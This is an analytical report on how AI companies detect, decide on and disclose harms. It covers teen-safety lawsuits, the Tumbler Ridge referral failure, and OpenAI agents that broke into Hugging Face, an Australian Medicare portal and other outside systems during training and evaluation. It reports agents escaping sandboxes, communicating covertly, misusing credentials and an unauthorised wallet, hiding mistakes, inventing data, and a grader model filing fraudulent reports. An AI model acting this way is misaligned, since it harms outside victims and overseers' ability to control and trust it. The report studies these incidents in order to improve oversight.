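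In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Such conversations would be hard for a filter to catch, because a discussion of Aristotle's idea of a flourishing life contains few of the words that normally trigger one.

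The Habib case is one of 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). At the beginning of December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, so their accounts of what ChatGPT did and what OpenAI knew remain allegations.

### OpenAI's protections for teenagers

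OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025, about five and a half months after Adam Raine's death and five weeks after his parents sued. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects a serious risk. When the company announced its plans, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2025) objected that "just labeling something a teen version does not make it safe for teens." In October, Common Sense Media (2025) tested the updated product and rated it "High Risk". OpenAI began estimating users' ages automatically in January 2026, so it could apply the protections to teenagers who had not given their real age.

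OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of filters, instructions and features that OpenAI switches on for users it believes to be 13 to 17. According to So (2026), in *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*, it restricts content about suicide, self-harm and romance. OpenAI also promised alerts about eating disorders, but these did not start until 10 September, more than three weeks after the announcement.

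Common Sense Media's testing arm ran tests on ordinary teenage accounts that summer and repeated them after the launch, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half before the launch and half after. It published the results on 7 October in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which reported five main failures. The institute gave the product its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. OpenAI disputed the findings in a reply to Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*).

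| Protection | What the testers found | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts, after up to an hour of explicit talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Many accounts had not finished linking, which can take several hours |
| Help in a crisis | No crisis line, professional or medical service in 26% of the replies that called for one | Its own larger data show under-18s seeing more crisis lines |
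| Limits on acting like a friend | Replies that still implied feelings and preferences, sometimes almost word for word as before | General objection that the tests do not reflect how the safeguards work |
| Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers | A "Show me the answer" button, and an easy exit during hours set by a parent | The exit is deliberate |
| Age detection | Accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in adult mode after the user claimed to be 13 | A prediction can take up to two weeks |

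OpenAI's objection about the alerts is partly valid. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than the required three hours, though others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. But OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft, so a parent setting up the controls in September would have had no reason to expect the delay.

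The testers also used accounts with weeks of history, where linking was not in doubt. Before the launch, one of these accounts produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Another produced two alerts after the launch, both within the hour. OpenAI had made its alerts faster, but they did not include the time of the conversation, and the system sent no more when the testers kept raising suicide and disordered eating.

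For the crisis test, three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a referral. ChatGPT suggested a crisis line, a professional or a medical service in 77% of those cases before the launch and 74% afterwards, a difference of about six prompts, which is too few to show a real decline. How often it offered crisis lines fell more, from 33% to 23%, and from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm. But it told teenagers to speak to a trusted adult more often, in 94% of the replies, up from 87%, and the psychiatrists judged much of its advice sound.

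OpenAI's figures could also be correct. If more teenagers raised these subjects during the summer, ChatGPT could have displayed more crisis lines in total even while becoming less likely to offer one in reply to any given message. Outsiders cannot check this because, as the institute notes, OpenAI has not published safety data for each feature.

The age test lasted seven days, half the two weeks that OpenAI says age prediction may take, which limits what the test can show. Even so, a 13-year-old could spend those two weeks with weaker protection than ChatGPT for Teens provides, even if ChatGPT acknowledged the user's age in its replies, as it did in the test.

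Some safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused every request that the testers recognised as romantic or sexual role-play, and it generally did not give instructions for self-harm. The second finding is relevant to the Raine suit, whose most serious allegation is that ChatGPT gave practical help. But the Raines describe a relationship that developed over months, which a one-hour session cannot reproduce.

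The institute also acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not explain all the differences. It acknowledged, too, that the researchers did not measure how consistently different people scored the replies. Common Sense Media disclosed that the institute's backers include the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but says funders have no control over the results. On balance, the test is good evidence that parents should not rely on the alerts, but weaker evidence that the August launch made ChatGPT more dangerous.

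### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection system flagged the ChatGPT account of a young woman in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, because of conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They decided against it, and the company banned the account.

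On 10 February 2026 the woman, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before taking her own life. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to offer its information.

At the time of the ban, OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Its staff concluded that the June conversations did not meet this standard. There are reasons for a high threshold. People write violent fiction or vent anger without meaning to hurt anyone, and a visit from armed police can itself be dangerous. Because planned attacks are rare, most reports under a looser rule would be false alarms.

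The decision depended largely on the word "imminent". The attack was eight months away, so the employees may have applied the rule correctly and still reached a disastrous result. Banning her account also made OpenAI less able to notice if the danger grew, since it could no longer read what she wrote there. The company disclosed after the attack that she had opened a second account, which its systems had not connected to the first. That detection failure was secondary, because human reviewers had already read the warning and OpenAI had enough information to make the referral that Altman later said he regretted not making.

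Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the deaths. The police already knew the household. They had visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have prompted officers to look again, or they might have just filed it with the other warnings.

OpenAI changed its procedures within weeks. Canadian ministers summoned its representatives in February, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, told them that the government would impose changes if the company did not make them quickly. OpenAI created a direct line of contact with the Canadian police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). It also told the government that it had loosened its criteria for reporting accounts, which no longer required a user to have discussed a target, a method and a time. OpenAI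 said that under the new rules it would have referred the account it banned in June.

Altman apologised to the town's residents in a letter dated 23 April 2026, ten weeks after the shooting. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote. Unlike Zuckerberg's statement to the families in the Senate, the letter named a specific failure by the company. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". He had already asked for a single national threshold for when AI companies must alert the police, so that the decision would not depend on each company's policy.

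Seven families had sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, and in September 30 more plaintiffs joined them, including school staff and pupils who had witnessed the attack, according to Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, and called its conduct inexcusable. He said the province intended to join the litigation, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The plaintiffs still have to show that OpenAI owed them a legal duty to call the police, which the company did not concede by apologizing for failing to call.

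### The three cases by type of delay

| Delay | Character.AI | OpenAI and Adam Raine | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Unknown; at most eight months from Setzer's death to his mother's suit | Close to none, if the filters flagged his messages as his parents allege | None for the first account, which OpenAI found eight months before the attack |
| Decision | About a year from the suit to the decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s | No known decision by a person before his death | Staff decided in June 2025 not to refer; OpenAI changed the rule in February 2026 |
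| Notification | No alert to parents existed | No alert to parents existed until September 2025 | About eight months; the police heard after the attack |
| Remedy | 26 days from the announcement to the new limit, which Kentucky considers incomplete | Five weeks from the suit to parental controls, whose alerts were still unreliable a year later | About two weeks from the attack to new criteria, which nobody outside has tested |

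Character.AI's clearest delay was in deciding to remove the feature at the centre of a parent's complaint. By October 2024 at the latest, the company knew of a death that the parent blamed on its product. It spent the following year adding warnings and filters before it decided to remove the feature, which then took less than a month.

The Raine case is harder to classify. If the parents are right about the 377 flags, OpenAI had received a first sign of danger. But if no employee read the messages, nobody there had yet recognised a danger they could report to the family. More accurate filters would not have changed that without a rule for referring the most serious cases to a human reviewer or a parent. The September 2025 alerts were meant to make such referrals, so their failures in the 2026 test matter more than the flaws in Study mode.

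In the Tumbler Ridge case, software found the account and employees discussed it. A better detector would have brought the same conversations to the same employees, who would have applied the same threshold for calling the police. A different threshold, or someone outside the company with the authority to make that judgement, might have changed the outcome in June 2025.

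## What if the harm happens before the product is released?

Character.AI and ChatGPT were already public when their users came to harm, but an AI agent can do damage before release, while its developers are still training or evaluating it. In training, they give the model many practice tasks and tools such as a web browser, then adjust it to repeat whatever an automatic grader scored highly. In evaluation, they give it similar tasks and measure how well it does. In both cases, the model runs commands on real computers. Developers usually confine it to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but if the isolation fails, the model can reach the systems of people who don't know it exists.

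Some evaluations also remove protections that the released product would have. Testers who want to know how well a model can hack switch off the filters that normally block such requests, because otherwise they would be measuring the filters. The model may then be more dangerous in the laboratory than it will be as a product. A safety check just before release comes after months of such work, and a company that plans to keep the model for its own research has no obvious point at which to run one.

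### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems to look for the answers to a test they were taking. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Two models took part. GPT-5.6 Sol was new on the market, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

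OpenAI had several warnings. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, although agents on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging such notes and other cases of agents using the internet when they should have had no access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

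On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the open internet on 8 July, and the breach of Hugging Face began three days later.

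For the July breach, the detection delay was zero, because the first sign came about six weeks before the harm. The decision delay was long, because OpenAI didn't stop ExploitGym until 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the internal team's observation. It had acted once in between, on 5 July, but it treated the problem as a fault in one service. The leaders who handled that incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Unlike in the Tumbler Ridge case, where employees had read the warning and weighed it against a rule, different people held different parts of this warning and nobody put them together.

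OpenAI has accepted some of this criticism. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), uses "should have" instead of "could have" in the same sentence.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July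 it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because its attacker had used them, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI connected the incident to its agents nine days after the breach began. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July, so the notification delay was very short. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Few people had suggested that it did, but the warnings of May and June raise the question of whether the company was careful enough.

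### Training or evaluation?

Accounts of the incident differ on whether the agents were in training or under evaluation. Willison, a software developer who reconstructed the events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, starts with a training run on 7 May. News reports often mention only testing. OpenAI's technical report supports both accounts, for different months: the activity in May arose in training runs, and the July breach happened during evaluations. (A chronology at the end of the report calls the task of 12 May an evaluation, but the main text places it in training.)

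The order matters because the research model was trained while agents could still exchange notes and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning from one of the training runs that produced it. During that run, agents increasingly probed parts of the system outside their task, and their unauthorised communication became more serious. The grader sometimes rewarded such behaviour, which made it more likely to recur. The model had learned the habits that made it dangerous before the July evaluation began.

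The test itself made things worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to look for a way round the task the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company had tuned the system with knowledge of this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the test continued. A new rule may therefore matter more than the new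 monitor. It requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### What Reuters found in September

OpenAI's August report described an agent using a Hugging Face user's leaked credential on 13 May to look for a biology file. In September, Raphael Satter of Reuters reported more extensive activity in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), carried by Claims Journal. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, had found evidence that agents took over two users' accounts and used them to probe Hugging Face's servers, starting on 13 May. Two outside experts who reviewed his evidence agreed that the behaviour matched that of OpenAI's agents.

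OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. The researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went beyond what the August report described, but stressed that there was no sign of a breach in May. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July incident.

Wiedermann-Moeller believes that OpenAI could have prevented the July breach if it had caught this behaviour in May. That may be true, but only if the company had then cut off its agents' internet access or stopped the runs. It did neither after an internal team saw agents on the internet that month.

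### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June another OpenAI agent entered a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, runs the site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November, which give a more exact timeline than is available for most cases.

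| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | At most 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
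| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness is real | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The public hears of it | 97 |

The AI Incident Database dates the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved public and non-public data. According to OpenAI's email, it read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

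The company found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything, kept its access, or reached patients' records, other personal information or passwords. Australian officials also knew of no personal Medicare information it had accessed. As far as anyone knows, the direct harm was therefore small, although both statements depend on the surviving records.

OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of the delay. The detection delay was at most 54 days, and the company found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, not through an alarm in June. The notification delay was at least 29 days, and longer if staff recognised the breach before 12 August. On 26 August, when OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face and promised to share what it was learning, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks and had not told Australia.

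For that month, Services Australia did not know about the weakness in the government's own website and could not repair it. Anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. The agency's staff were working on repairs within three days of reading the email.

The government was responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. Its staff took about 36 hours to notice the email, though OpenAI was partly responsible for that because it wrote to an inbox for tips from the public. That inbox is reasonable for a stranger who spots a flaw, but a company reporting that its own software had broken into a government system could also have telephoned. The agency then needed time to check the claim. It is harder to explain why nine days passed before the message reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body most likely to understand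 the implications of an escaped agent.

The government had some reason to delay telling the public, since an early announcement could have drawn attackers to the site. The documents also show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Ministers have since used the case to argue for an AI safety law in 2027.

### The 19 cases OpenAI had published by October

OpenAI set up a public page for incidents like these after the Hugging Face breach. By 16 October the page listed 19 cases of "misalignment", meaning that a model ignored its instructions or did something its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most of them happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

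The four newest entries all covered incidents from June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It rated two as critical. In one, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead. The automatic grader marked some of the resulting answers right and others wrong, and did not consistently flag the behaviour. In the other critical case, an agent looking up public data ended up changing live systems. A third agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and spent money from the wallet on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September.

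Six earlier entries, published on 16 September, were mostly less dramatic. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe models that hid their mistakes, invented missing historical data and uploaded files to public websites without asking. All six cases occurred during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Forlini puts the earliest case in January, but Fried and Sabin mention an upload in October of the previous year.

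The nineteen published cases are few beside the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed, but they can't be turned into a rate, because OpenAI decides what to publish and can publish only what it has found. Outsiders found some cases first. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' attack on RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective had discovered it. If that is correct, OpenAI had trouble detecting what its own agents were doing.

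A second case concerned disclosure. Agents took over a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this does not fully address the accusation about executives.

In September OpenAI also published a procedure for future cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a suspected incident and, if overruled, can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer.

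That exception covers cases where someone outside the company has been harmed, and it would presumably have covered the Medicare breach. Delaying publication in such cases is reasonable because the victim may need time to fix the vulnerability. But this is no reason to delay telling the victim, and a fixed deadline for that private warning would have helped Services Australia more than a faster public report.

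OpenAI has changed its research practices too. It said on its incident page that it had blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, tightened its security and improved its grading. It now also monitors all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, in which its agents are trained by trial and reward. These measures directly address the faults of May to July, but they have not ended the misbehaviour. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as an automatic grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about what it had found. This time OpenAI published the case on its public page within ten days.

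### Evaluating a model before the company uses it

The research model that led the Hugging Face breach had no release date, so a rule requiring safety tests before release would never have applied to it. This is the main argument for evaluating models before a company uses them internally. A more useful trigger for testing would be the moment a model first gets tools, network access or permission to work on the company's own code, because its mistakes can then affect other people. The problem is not limited to OpenAI. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

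OpenAI now accepts much of this argument. It plans to evaluate models for misaligned behaviour throughout their development, including those it uses only internally or to train other models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, also investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report.

ExploitGym was itself an evaluation, and testing a model's hacking ability before release does not help if the model escapes during the test. Developers would first need to establish that the sandbox holds, and then whether the model tends to overstep its instructions, before running a full-strength hacking test with the safeguards off. They would also need to repeat these checks, because training keeps changing the model. The behaviour behind the July breach became more common during a training run, so a clean result in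 the first week might have meant little in the sixth. OpenAI says it will set thresholds at which staff must step in during training.

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. If so, a company might gain more from properly sealing its network than from studying its model's tendencies. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both weak internal controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. The events of July support Chen's view. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and within two days agents had found others. Better security would have made the breach less likely, but a company that relies on security alone has to find every weakness before its models do.

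OpenAI could also use its existing safeguards more widely. When it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT for customers, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Researchers sometimes need to study a model without those protections, but that need is not obvious for an agent gathering figures on medical spending, as in the Medicare case.

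Caution before release slows a company's work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models, moved staff to safety work and delayed its Astra model. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company described the effect on its research as significant. A company in a close race with its rivals will be reluctant to accept such delays alone. OpenAI already had an internal policy on when to stop, and Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, cites experts who think the models in the July breach may have reached a level of risk at which that policy required a temporary pause in their development. OpenAI stopped training the research model on 25 July, 12 days after the breach ended. Outside rules may not help, since Europe's reporting duties may not cover a model that a company keeps to itself, according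 to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

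## Why do companies respond late, and what do they do when they respond?

Once a harm is public, a company may apologise, deny it, switch off a feature, pay the victims or promise to investigate. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) counts how often the press reports such responses. The researchers gathered 9,705 entries, each with one news article, from three archives of incidents involving AI and automation (the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC). For each article, a language model listed what anyone had done about the incident, then sorted the list into up to five of 32 types of response. The researchers analysed 6,893 entries, after excluding those whose articles reported no response and losing nine to a formatting error.

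| Response | Share of the entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal action by courts, police, regulators or people who sue | 33.5–44.6% | A teenager's parents sue OpenAI |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% | Microsoft examines an accidental leak of its internal data |
| Restriction of the product or its use | 19.5–25.2% | OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in Italy after a regulator's order |
| Payments and limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% | Air Canada compensates a passenger whom its chatbot misled |
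| Training and support | 10.8–16.5% | Character.AI hires a head of trust and safety |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% | An executive brushes off a protest |

The ranges in the table cover the three archives, and one entry can count towards several rows. Testing and auditing was not among the most common responses in any archive. It ranked below response types with shares of 31% in the AI Incident Database, 24% in the OECD's monitor and 21% in AIAAIC, so its own share was at most those figures. The highest figure in the table is for legal action, which other people mostly take against a company.

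These figures reflect news coverage as well as corporate behaviour. Reporters are more likely to cover a lawsuit than a changed filter, so the share for legal action is probably too high. A company's silence rarely makes the news, so the share for denial and avoidance is probably too low. The researchers counted promises as responses without checking whether anyone kept them, and did not measure how long a response took or whether it worked. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, accepts that press reports are a poor guide to why a system failed, but defends them as a record of how developers, victims and lawmakers behave afterwards.

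The sorting was also rough. Two people who independently labelled 300 of the entries chose identical sets of labels for only 81. The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other, so the overall shares are probably sound, but individual entries can be wrong. For example, an article about ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons counts as a restriction because it also mentions that Apple had suspended a different product. The researchers told the model to look for apologies, but none of the 32 types is an apology, so the study cannot show how often companies apologise.

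### What an apology does

W. Timothy Coombs, who studies how organisations communicate in a crisis, developed what he calls situational crisis communication theory. As Popchanovska and colleagues summarise it, a company's response depends on how far people hold it responsible, and there are three kinds:

- **Deny:** reject the accusation, attack the accuser or blame someone else. Meta called its former researchers' claims of suppressed evidence "nonsense".
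- **Diminish:** offer an excuse, or argue that the harm is smaller than it looks. Meta's head of research pointed out that some of the Instagram studies covered only 40 teenagers.
- **Rebuild:** apologise or pay compensation. Altman's letter to the residents of Tumbler Ridge is an example.

Coombs advises companies to concede more when the public blames them more. This advice is meant to protect a company's reputation, and a company could follow it perfectly while its product stayed dangerous. A denial may be true and an excuse may be fair, but Popchanovska and colleagues write that a false denial can prolong the harm, because regulators and courts take longer to learn what they need to know.

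Experiments suggest that apologies help less than their prominence implies. Coombs and Sherry Holladay reported in 2008 that people who read about a crisis judged the organisation about as favourably when it expressed sympathy or offered compensation as when it fully apologised. A company's lawyers may also prefer sympathy because California's rules of evidence protect expressions of sympathy after an accident but not admissions of fault. This may be why executives say they are sorry for what a family has been through without saying what their company did.

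Which response works best also depends on the type of accusation. In experiments published in 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. Meta's public statements fit this pattern. The company admitted to being "too slow" in Myanmar but has denied hiding research.

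The largest test of apologies involved 1.5 million Uber customers who had just had a late ride. Basil Halperin and colleagues found that an apology worked best when it came with a coupon for a future trip, and that repeated apologies could be worse than none. They measured what customers later spent, which is very different from how a bereaved family regards a company. Still, the result suggests that companies that apologise every year for a new version of the same fault could be making things worse for themselves.

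For the people at risk, an apology is useful only if a remedy comes with it. The company has to name what went wrong, make a change by a stated date, and let someone else check that the change works. Altman named a failure in his letter, and OpenAI had already changed its rules for contacting the police, but no outsider has tested the new rules. Meta's settlement with the states has deadlines and an independent auditor, but Meta admits no wrongdoing.

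Companies often publish the results of their own checks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. For a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. These claims are more specific than most apologies, but OpenAI both set the standard and judged the results, and a percentage improvement does not show how many bad responses remain.

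Outside checks of OpenAI's products have had mixed results. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had earlier worked with OpenAI, found that a newer model did much better in simulated mental health crises (MIT Media Lab, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that promised protections were not working as described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The two groups examined different products at different times, so both may be right. Parents would not have learned of either result from OpenAI's own percentages.

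### Who bears the cost, and who has doubts

Companies may respond late partly because they do not bear most of the harm. Popchanovska and colleagues describe two cases that suggest a company's losses may have little to do with the harm it causes. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline admitted that the advice was misleading but did not refund him, and a tribunal ordered it to pay about C$812. When Google's chatbot Bard made a mistake about a telescope in a promotional video, nobody was hurt, but the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion, probably because investors were worried about Google's position in AI.

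OpenAI's behaviour before the Hugging Face breach also fits this explanation. The company acted within a day when its agents crashed one of its own services, but carried on after they reached the open internet, where the likely victims were other people. However, a crash is much easier to notice than an agent browsing a website, so the case does not show whether self-interest or poor visibility explains the difference.

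In the complaints filed in September 2026 over Tumbler Ridge, plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police and that the public relations team overruled them, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, was not involved and that public relations played no part. One complaint makes the claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it at first hand. Until documents or testimony support it, the allegation is weak evidence about why OpenAI did not act.

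Early signs can also be ambiguous. In March 2025, OpenAI and MIT researchers published troubling findings about heavy ChatGPT users. Safety researchers suggested prompting users to take a break during very long sessions. MIT Media Lab cites three employees who said that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. The safety researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and the idea stalled until reports of severe effects on some users emerged months later.

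Doubts about the study, even if justified, were a poor reason to drop the reminder. The more a company would lose by acting wrongly, the more evidence it should require. It should want strong evidence before withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It would lose little by showing a message that suggests a break, and OpenAI could have tested the message on some users and compared them with others, which would also have improved the evidence. Meta's researchers and executives had similar arguments about surveys of teenagers, and there too the doubts about causation did not prevent the company from testing low-risk protections.

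### Lawyers and rivals

In American lawsuits, the other side can demand a company's internal documents. A memo warning of a danger can help prove that the company knew about it, which may make the company liable or increase the damages. This gives employees a reason not to write warnings down and managers a reason not to commission research. Former Meta researchers say the company's lawyers restricted their work on children for this kind of reason, which Meta denies.

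Written records can also help the defence. In the Raine case, OpenAI and the parents both rely on the company's records. Meta's research on teenagers was not the only reason it lost its first trial in New Mexico. The state complained that the company's public statements contradicted that research, and more careful statements would have avoided the contradiction. Fear of lawsuits may well explain why a company avoids looking for a problem. It is a weaker explanation for leaving a documented problem alone, because a company can defend itself in court more easily if it fixed the problem promptly than if it ignored a memo about it.

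Competition is another common explanation. Oreskovic (2024) writes in *Can we afford to let AI companies ask for forgiveness* that Silicon Valley's favourite business model is asking for forgiveness instead of permission. One of his examples is the AI search feature that Google switched on for all its American users in May 2024, with no way to opt out. It told people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. By the end of the month, Google had explained that the feature could not recognise satire, and the company had limited the feature's use of satirical material.

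That example supports the claim that companies release products too early, but Google fixed the problem quickly. Competition is more likely to delay a safeguard that reduces how much people use a product, because those users may go to a rival. Limiting teenagers' screen time might drive users away, unlike correcting a search feature, which would explain why Meta made its stricter limits depend on its rivals. Character.AI's long hesitation over ending open-ended chats for teenagers is also consistent with this explanation. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026 while its rivals continued theirs.

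### The people who read flagged chats

A company may respond late because too few people read the warnings. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Facebook had the same problem in Myanmar.

OpenAI has had many people reading chats for purposes other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that people read users' prompts, including some with sensitive personal details, to help improve the company's models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, gives an idea of the scale. Judging whether an answer is good takes different training from judging whether a threat is serious, so OpenAI could not simply move these contractors to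 safety work. But the programme makes it harder to argue that large-scale human review is impractical or that privacy rules it out.

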